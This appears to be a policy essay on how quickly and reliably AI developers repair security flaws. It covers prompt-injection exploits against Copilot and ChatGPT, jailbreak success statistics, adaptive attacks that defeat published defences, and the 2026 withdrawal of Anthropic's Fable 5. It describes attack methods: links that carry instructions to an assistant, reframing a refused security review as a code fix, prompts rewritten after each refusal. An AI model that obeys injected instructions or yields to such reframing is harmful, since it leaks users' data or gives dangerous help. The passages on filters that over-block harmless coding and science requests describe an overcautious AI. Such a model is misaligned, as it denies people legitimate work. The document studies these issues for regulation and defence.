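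Repair time also depends on what counts as the end of a repair. If a first attempt counted, Microsoft would have finished with EchoLeak in April. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in about seven weeks but didn't tell Radware, and acknowledged the flaw only on September 3, 77 days after the report. Kantra (2026), in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, calls the August repair of CoSnitch a final fix, which suggests there were earlier, partial ones. To meet a legal deadline, a company should probably have to test the repair and tell the person who reported the flaw, so that someone outside the company can check it. Radware checked the ShadowLeak repair and confirmed that its attack no longer worked, although it told SecurityWeek that a fairly large threat surface remained.

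Long repairs give other people time to find the same flaw. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, the company's notice about CoSnitch, credits three people with finding it. Only one of them works for Varonis, the security firm that reported it in December. Microsoft knew of no attacks that used the flaw, but if another researcher could find it in those eight months, a criminal could have too.

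These repairs probably didn't make the underlying models much harder to mislead, and they may not have needed to. SearchLeak depended on three weaknesses in sequence: a link could carry instructions to Copilot, the browser displayed parts of the answer before a safety check had finished, and a trusted Microsoft service could pass data to an outsider. Fixing any one would have stopped this attack, and engineers have dealt with the last two kinds in ordinary websites for years.

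Five cases can't show what is typical. Four of them are in products from one company, and security firms publicize the flaws that will impress potential customers.

### How many AI flaws ever get fixed

The largest body of data comes from Cobalt, which organizations hire to attack their systems and report the flaws it finds. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyzed more than 16,500 of these tests. Organizations had fixed 38% of the high-risk flaws found in tests of AI systems, up from 21% a year earlier. This was the lowest rate for any type of test. The typical organization fixes 86% of its high-risk flaws of all kinds.

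Cobalt sells these tests and benefits if AI security looks badly neglected. *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's announcement of the results, leads with the alarming figures. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because one is a share of all flaws and the other describes a typical organization. Cobalt's customers are mostly organizations that use AI in their own products, so the data are weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic or OpenAI repairs a model. But Cobalt's counting method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

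For software in general, Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* puts the median time to fix a serious flaw at 37 days in 2024, down from 112 in 2017. Organizations with more than 5,000 employees took 61 days, and those with 100 or fewer took 27. For AI flaws, Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* says the average repair time is rising because organizations have moved on to flaws that require redesign or retraining.

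That explanation suits Cobalt's customers, but it could well be right. For example, an organization might have 100 serious AI flaws one year and fix the easiest 21, taking 20 days for each. If it has 100 again the next year, and fixes 21 easy ones in 20 days each and 17 hard ones in 90 days each, its average repair time rises from 20 days to 51, even though it is doing a better job. A regulator that looked only at repair times would reward organizations for leaving hard flaws unfixed, so it also needs to know what share of flaws were fixed.

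It should also be careful about whom it asks. In Cyentia's 2026 report, 57% of senior executives said their organization consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people who do the work agreed.

### What fits into 30 or 60 days

Device makers must fix an uncontrolled risk within 60 days to avoid filing a report, and from 2028 Project Zero will give software vendors 30 days. A developer can easily ban an account, switch off a feature or change a system prompt within 30 days, and the experience of Sangfor and Anthropic suggests it can usually retrain a classifier in that time too. Further training of a large model might fit into 60 days if the developer had already planned a new version, but a redesign like CaMeL would almost certainly take longer.

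But the FDA also accepts a compensating control that reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Under the same rule, Microsoft could have met the deadline for EchoLeak by stopping Copilot from reading email from outside the customer's company while the flaw was being fixed. Many customers would have hated this, and whether it would have been worth it depends on how likely an attack was in those four months. Microsoft was in the best position to judge that, but it also had the most to lose from switching the feature off.

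Under a 60-day limit of this kind, a company that needs longer for a redesign would have to either disable a feature or explain to a regulator why the remaining risk is acceptable. The limit wouldn't make redesigns faster, but requiring that choice seems reasonable for a flaw that could empty a company's mailboxes.

### Customers who stay on an old version

Developers often let deployers "pin" a version, so that the deployer's product keeps using the same model after a newer one comes out. The maker of the device that summarizes referral letters, for example, might pin the version it has tested.

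If the developer hosts the pinned version, it can still make most repairs, such as banning an attacker or putting a new classifier in front of every version it offers. The deployer misses only further training, which changes the model itself. A sensible policy would be to protect the old version with a classifier immediately, give deployers a fixed period to test the new version, and then retire the old one. The developer would have to announce the period in advance, much as the FDA wants device makers to announce when support will end.

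Deployers who run the software themselves can delay for much longer. In *The Disclosure Vacuum Is a Remediation Vacuum in Disguise*, Münch, whose company sells security software, describes a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. The flaw had the maximum CVSS score of 10. Flowise's maintainers released a fix in September 2025, but attackers were still exploiting the flaw in April 2026. This was a conventional flaw, unrelated to any model's behavior, but nothing suggests that the same deployers would replace a model faster, since that takes more testing. Seven months is a long time to leave a flaw unpatched if attackers can turn a patch into a working attack in half an hour, as The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports.

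### Copies that no repair reaches

When someone runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the developer can't close the user's account or update that copy remotely. If the developer releases a safer version, a man who wants help attacking a hospital has no reason to switch to it.

Even if he did switch, he could undo the new version's safety training, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Unlearning can be undone too. The developer's best opportunity is before release, when it can remove dangerous material from the training data. The model may still piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources, and the user can supply missing information himself.

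Honest deployers of open-weight models are better able to protect their copies. If a hospital runs such a model for its staff behind a classifier, a supplier like Sangfor could update the classifier within a day or so of confirming a new attack. The hospital can also limit which records the model reads and what it may send. But each organization has to repair its own copy, and it can do so only if someone tells it about the flaw. Developers usually don't know who has downloaded their models, so they would have to publish the warning where attackers can read it too.

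## Whether a repair holds

Hospira's update for the Symbiq pump closed its access ports, and anyone could check the repair by trying to connect. A closed port stays closed no matter who tries to connect or how often. Software patches sometimes fail, as Microsoft's first fix for EchoLeak did, but an engineer can usually read the new code and see why the old attack no longer works.

Nobody can read a retrained model or classifier in that way. The repair makes a bad answer less likely, but people can phrase requests in an unlimited number of ways, so testers can only try some of them and estimate the rest. This is true of almost every jailbreak repair. Prompt injection is partly an exception, because some of its repairs are limits in ordinary software, such as requiring the accountant's approval for new addresses, and a few tests are enough to show that these work.

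### The arithmetic of a 99% repair

Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique reported in June in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer closes the attacker's account after ten attempts, that chance falls to about 10%. A classifier that looks weak on its own can therefore be useful when combined with account bans, as long as the attacker can't easily open new accounts.

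Proving that a repair is this good takes a lot of testing. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n test attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs a clean run so long that it would happen less than 5% of the time if the rate were p or higher:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Chance in 1,000 attempts | Clean trials needed to show that the rate is lower |
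|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | About 30,000 |

A single successful attack during the test raises the number of trials needed to meet the 0.1% standard from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Sending 3,000 requests is easy to automate, but the answers also have to be judged. In tests by FAR.AI, an automated judge missed 23.6% of the answers that people counted as real jailbreaks. With that miss rate, a tester would need about 3,900 trials with no detected jailbreaks.

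### When attempts aren't independent

Real results can differ greatly from this formula. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document in which a developer publishes a model's safety tests) reports that 17.8% of single prompt injection attempts succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. In the tests, at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

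The likely explanation is that some test situations were easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so further attempts achieved little. The formula therefore overestimates the success of an attacker who keeps trying the same thing against a target that resists it.

An average failure rate can also hide very different weaknesses. One classifier might let any given prompt through about once in 100 tries, while another might always block 99 wordings and always let the hundredth through. Both would fail 1% of the time in a test that used every wording equally often, but anyone who found the hundredth wording could share it and reuse it with success every time. A developer that reports a 99% block rate should therefore repeat the attacks that got through and publish how often they work again.

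The more serious problem is that 3,000 clean trials are evidence only about attacks like the ones in the test. An attacker looks for something that isn't on the tester's list, rather than picking from it at random.

### Attackers who respond to the repair

The clearest evidence on whether repairs hold comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in which a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attacks had almost never succeeded against most of these defences in their original tests, which typically used fixed lists of known attacks or general attack programs not adapted to the defence.

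Nasr and colleagues tested defences with adaptive attacks. In these attacks, a program proposes a text, gets a score for how close it came to working, keeps the best attempts and revises them. In one version, a language model had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each task, and training along the way made it a better attacker. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

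| Type of defence | Examples | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

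Fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. A regulator who approved a repair based on that figure would have been badly misled, even though the original testers had reported it honestly. In a direct comparison on some of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded on every task.

These results are weak evidence of how hard the attacks would be in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not tightly limit computing power, and for the filters they gave the attacking program the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would have no reason to reveal. Nobody closed the attackers' accounts. Most of the defences were research projects rather than the full set of layers around a product like Fable 5. The study is much better evidence against fixed tests than against the defences, and Nasr and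 colleagues still recommend filters as a useful but limited layer.

Adapting an attack may not take much effort, though. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, ran automated attacks on Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all confirmed jailbreaks came from a program that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, and it usually succeeded within one or two revisions.

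AI4I warns that at millions of interactions a day, even a small success rate produces a steady stream of harmful answers. The success rate applies only to interactions that are attacks, so the number of harmful answers also depends on how common attacks are. If a service had 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 was an attack, a 0.2% success rate would mean two successful attacks a day.

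### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own experts attack AI companies' safeguards and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

The institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons in two leading models released six months apart. The older model took 10 minutes, using a technique that was already public. The newer one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a technique. The institute expects that a beginner would need far longer.

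Progress was very uneven, however. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer can evidently repair one subject well and leave the others almost unchanged, so a regulator checking whether a repair has worked also has to ask which subjects it covers.

More capable models aren't automatically better at resisting attacks. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks, and found that differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. It attributes most of the variation to how much work companies do on their safeguards. OpenAI, for example, searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100 chip.

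Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which summarizes OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. Penligent sells security tools, but the finding is consistent with the institute's earlier results.

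The institute's test of GPT-5.5 in April shows how a repair can go unchecked. After the institute broke the safeguards in six hours, OpenAI updated them several times. The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. The repair may have worked, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm it at the time. A legal duty to repair would need a rule for this case, such as keeping the deadline running until the tester has a working copy.

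### Two models that held and two that broke

In July 2026 FAR.AI compared four companies' models under the same conditions. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

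The attacks had to produce help with five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To avoid running every attack on all 360 harmful requests, Timm and colleagues first tried each one on eight requests per subject. They tried those that worked on at least half on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round on all 72 requests for the subject. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

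| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cost estimate is the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts needed to test an attack and by the number of attacks someone would have to test before one worked. It assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so it is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay. It also depends on the attacker's method. Someone who tests each attack briefly before trying it thoroughly would pay about $390 to break Gemini in a typical subject, while someone who skips the brief test would pay about $3,300. The models ranked in the same order under every setting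 Timm and colleagues tried.

The $14,000 figure is only a minimum, because no attack worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues calculated it with the same reasoning that puts a rate below 0.1% after 3,000 trials without a success. A test with ten times as many attacks and no successes would have given a minimum about ten times as high. The figure therefore depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried, and a company could raise its own minimum just by paying for a bigger test.

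FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, because they would have been too expensive to run on this scale. The omission probably explains why GPT-5.6 Sol held up in July although the UK institute had broken GPT-5.6 in every round before launch. OpenAI had also worked on the reported attacks in the meantime. A model that passes FAR.AI's test may still fall to a good expert within a day.

A failure is much more informative than a pass, because the attacks needed few resources and mostly used public material. Repairs can also be uneven. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four subjects. Gemini also resisted the biology attacks.

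*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every subject, although Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology. It also gives the cost of breaking Grok for cyberattacks as $24, while their table lists $206. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion that Grok is poorly defended, but they might affect a fine or a repair order.

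FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard, which a model meets if none of these known or easily found jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues set this standard at what other companies already achieve with publicly described methods, which is a good answer to a developer that says the repair is impossible.

### Prompt injection rates in the system cards

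A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* noted that prompt injection success rates had fallen over the year. They have continued to fall. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a test by the security company Gray Swan.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of injections the model resisted in OpenAI's own test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In Gray Swan's test, which used 1,810 selected attacks, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

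The number of attempts greatly changes the loss when the stranger emails 2,000 small firms and makes an average of $5,000 from each one he gets into. If he sent each firm one message and succeeded 0.21% of the time, he would get into about 4 firms, and the loss would be $21,000. If he sent each firm 15 messages and succeeded with 8.5% of them, he would get into 170, and the loss would be $850,000. Both rates are for the same model. A company that wants to look secure will prefer to quote the single-attempt rate, so a rule should specify the number of attempts.

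OpenAI's own test is also the easier one to do well on, because it uses attacks from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that the company trains its models against. OpenAI was more careful with its fixed jailbreak tests, where an attacker that played no part in the training wrote half of the prompts. Separately, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and monitoring still have to catch the other 8.5%.

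In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its AI web browser, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it. David C takes much the same view. The comparison with scams is useful for a regulator because banks have duties to limit fraud even though nobody expects them to end it.

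### What the impossibility proofs show

Some researchers have tried to prove that no repair can be complete. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Safety training makes the bad part's share, α, very small. But each sentence in a prompt that the bad part would be more likely to write shifts the balance towards it. In a simplified version, if each such sentence is r times as likely to come from the bad part, then after n sentences the odds in favor of bad behavior are

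α / (1 − α) × rⁿ

If α is one in a million and r is 10, eight sentences bring the odds to about 100 to 1. If further training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only three more sentences to reach the same odds. On this view, training that makes a behavior rarer without removing it only forces the attacker to write a longer prompt.

The result depends on the assumption that a real model behaves like such a mixture and that its two parts are different enough for a prompt to separate them. It doesn't apply to behavior that training has removed completely. It shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that anyone can find it with little effort, and it doesn't account for classifiers outside the model, which might detect an odd prompt.

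In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no efficient filter on prompts can work, because an attacker can write harmful prompts that the filter can't tell from harmless ones. The model has enough computing power to work out such a prompt's hidden meaning, but the filter does not. The proof depends on certain cryptographic problems being hard to solve, as most computer security does.

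They prove this for models that could exist, not for Claude or ChatGPT specifically. The result also covers only filters that work from outside the model. A developer can instead monitor the numbers inside the model, or its reasoning, after the model has decoded the prompt. Timm and colleagues recommend both, and Anthropic and OpenAI have used monitoring of this sort. So the proof is a reason not to rely on a filter that uses far less compute than the model, but a much weaker reason to give up on safeguards.

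These results, like the proofs by Pant and colleagues and by Vassilev, count only against a rule requiring that nobody be able to bypass a model's safeguards. Testing couldn't confirm compliance with such a rule either, because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a test can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

### What a regulator could test

There is no agreed method yet for testing whether a repair holds. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, notes that this is true even for biological weapons, where companies have done some of their most careful work. But a regulator could start with existing tests.

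The cheapest check is a regression suite, a collection of past attacks that the developer reruns on every new version. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company does this for jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. MLCommons's benchmark of widely known jailbreaks could serve as a public version. A regression suite would catch old flaws that return after an update. It should also include harmless requests so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

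The weakness of a test set is that a developer can train on the attacks in it. The regulator could keep half of the attacks secret and replace them regularly. It would have to replace them anyway, because a test stops being useful once models nearly always pass it. OpenAI has dropped two of its own prompt injection tests because recent models had reached that point. Even a perfect score would only show that the old attacks no longer work.

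A cost-to-break threshold comes closer to what the public cares about. The rule might be that a tester following a published method can't find a universal jailbreak for less than, say, $10,000. The regulator would have to specify the method in detail, because the choice of method alone changed the typical cost of breaking Gemini more than eightfold. It would also have to raise the threshold over time, as AI models become cheaper to use and attackers' tools improve.

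The threshold should include the cost of experts' time as well as the price of the attempts. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, but the UK institute had needed only six hours to find one in April. At $200 an hour, that would be $1,200 of labor, far below a $10,000 threshold. OpenAI's updates after April may have raised the cost, though the institute couldn't confirm that.

For the most serious flaws, the best test is probably a retest by outsiders who know how the repair works and are allowed to adapt their attacks to it. When CAISI checked Anthropic's new classifier, it tested only whether the reported technique still worked. A full retest would also give the testers a fixed period, perhaps 40 hours, to find another way to the same result. They would need the exact version that customers use, with all its layers switched on.

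Testers should report how much time or money they needed, not just a pass or a fail. The better-defended of the institute's two models lasted a little over seven hours, so a rule that required 40 hours would have failed both, even though one was a 40-fold improvement on the other. A regulator could start with what the best-defended products achieve, as FAR.AI does, and tighten the requirement as they improve.

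There are too few skilled testers to retest the repair of every reported jailbreak. It would be sensible to require an outside retest only for flaws at the top of a severity scale and leave minor ones to the developer's regression suite. Before an outside retest, the developer would run a few thousand variations of the reported attack, so that the experts don't spend their 40 hours on something a program could have found. If the experts still break the repair in ten minutes, the developer hasn't reduced the risk by much, and the repair deadline should keep running until the developer does so or puts a compensating control in place.

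## Taking an AI model off the market

When a developer can't fix a flaw in time and no compensating control makes the risk acceptable, the last remedy is to withdraw the model. Nolan reported that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to halt access to a widely used commercial AI model for the first time. The model, Anthropic's Fable 5, had been on sale for three days. It returned to the market in under three weeks, but the government and Anthropic still disagree about whether it had a flaw that needed fixing.

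### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with safeguards to stop ordinary programmers from using it to hack infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

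Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model that week, found a way around some of the safeguards, and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just this one.

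Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down. Officials say they had already spent hours asking the company to act. According to the White House adviser David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order, and accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness".

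The two accounts are mostly consistent. In both, Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and left the model online. It's less clear whether the company had a real chance to fix the bypass. If the deadline was ninety minutes, Anthropic had time to switch the model off but not to train a classifier, so its only option under "fix or withdraw" was to withdraw the model.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10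 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were demanding safeguards nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, so Fable 5 could never have returned if the officials had held to this demand.

They settled for much less. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and releases. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it. The controls on both models ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

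### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who wrote about the PHP embargo, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She believes she was the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers asked several models for a security review of programs with publicly known flaws and of new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test whether a patch works.

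Fable 5 refused a task and then did much of the same work under another description, so the safeguard didn't work. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing is what people who defend software do every day, but that goes a little too far. Anthropic calls it a borderline case, in which the technique unlocked a task that the company blocks only as a precaution.

The danger of the unlocked task matters more. Anthropic gave the same task to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On Anthropic's CJS scale, this would mean a capability gain of about zero.

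Anthropic had a large stake in this result, but anyone with access to the models and the report could check it. A bigger limitation is that known and planted flaws are easy targets. A careful tester would choose them for safety, but testing on them can't show whether the technique also unlocks abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Anthropic says it exposed no such ability. Settling the question would require trying the technique on hard tasks where Fable 5 clearly beats Opus 4.8, and neither side has described such a test.

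One official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. A small hole in the safeguards matters more when the model is more capable, just as an open port matters more in an infusion pump than in a thermometer. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to We Got This Covered, a senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. This may only mean that the technique worked, which Anthropic didn't deny.

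The government also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would be the best reason for acting within a day. But Nolan notes that the evidence for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said officials never raised it with the company.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by giving more organizations access to Mythos. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over the military use of its models. Sacks denied that this dispute played a part. Because Lutnick's letter contained no reasons, outsiders can't tell who is right.

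### The new classifier and its cost

The new classifier catches the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it does, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. As Tom's Hardware points out, Fable 5 itself can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, since the classifier only keeps such requests from reaching the model.

Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, it is awkward for the government, because it covers the safeguards in place when Commerce issued the order.

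Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks, but even a small increase could affect many people because attacks are rare. Suppose that one coding request in 100,000 uses the technique and that the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the others. Out of 10 million requests, it would stop about 99 of the 100 attacks and block about 100,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 1,000 for every attack stopped.

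Moussouris had warned that nobody could fix this behavior without making the model worse for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says that this happened. One of her examples, a question about flatulence in bees that set off a bioweapons filter, involves a different safeguard and is weak evidence about the new one. Her stronger point is that large organizations may get access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while a small firm that wants to check its own code will have to use Opus 4.8 whenever the classifier flags its request.

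She also thinks the order pressured every US developer to adopt oversensitive safeguards. This seems likely, because a company that blocks too little could now lose its product overnight, which is worse for it than annoying customers by blocking too much.

### How the order compares with a device recall

Anthropic called the order a recall and objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for one. The closest equivalent in medical device law is an order under section 518(e), which the FDA can use when a manufacturer won't act on its own.

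| | FDA order under section 518(e) | Order of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute about dangerous medical devices | Export-control law |
| Evidence | The FDA states its grounds in the order | None in the letter; Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence |
| Severity finding | A reasonable probability of death or serious harm | None stated |
| Notice | A written order that identifies the device and the danger | A phone call, then a letter the same afternoon |
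| Right of reply | An informal hearing within 10 days, before any recall | Phone calls with officials; no hearing |
| Condition for return | The FDA cancels the order if its grounds prove inadequate, or ends it after a correction or removal | A license, or a decision by Commerce to lift the controls |

The FDA can also act quickly, halting a device's distribution before any hearing, but the manufacturer then knows what it has to disprove or repair. After the June order, Anthropic had to work out from conversations which jailbreak the government meant and how good a repair had to be. Lutnick wrote at the end that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Paubox reports, but the government had set no public standard for approval.

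The order also didn't match the danger, because it restricted access by nationality and a jailbreak works equally well for criminals of any nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order by blocking all foreign users, including harmless ones, and leaving the flawed model online for every American. An FDA order applies to a flawed device no matter who uses it. Nothing in the June letter suggests that anyone weighed the loss to users, as the FDA must.

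Amodei himself had proposed a few days earlier that the government be allowed to block models that pose unacceptable risks, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favoritism. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called what actually happened the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release.

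### Who can order a withdrawal in the US

Under export-control law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security. It does not have to consult the public first, so it can act within hours.

It is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Customers of Fable 5 send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, while the model's weights stay on those computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner in the US access to controlled technology can count as an export to their home country, but only if it "releases" the technology. Under a 2016 rule, potential access isn't a release, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service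 outside the export rules. In its letter, the department also cited a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners.

Access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because it makes distillation possible, though Commerce could argue that it does. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. In a similar case, the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the US the machine-readable version of a program as an export of this kind, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

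In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority at least plausible. He suggests that answers which help someone build a cyberweapon might themselves be controlled technology. On that theory, a blanket ban would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate. But he wrote before the letter became public, and Commerce had restricted the models themselves without mentioning particular kinds of answers. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

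The courts haven't settled the question. Legion, which makes software for litigators, sued in June but dropped the case once Fable 5 was available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Courts may therefore never review a short withdrawal, even if it was unlawful.

The executive order of June 2, 2026, gives the government no power to withdraw a model. As Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes, it tells national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework under which developers may volunteer unreleased models for review. The order explicitly rules out reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security adds that the president couldn't have created a licensing requirement without a supporting statute.

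In practice, a government request may differ little from an order. On June 26, two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that after what had happened to Anthropic, such requests were voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but a person familiar with the matter made the same point to Axios in June, predicting that companies would not "screw with the White House".

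Conner's follow-up article for Lawfare in October, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), points out that the administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether developers could share those models with other governments. A medical device maker can read the FDA's guidance before it designs a product, but an AI developer outside the framework can't find out in advance what would get its model approved or taken off the market.

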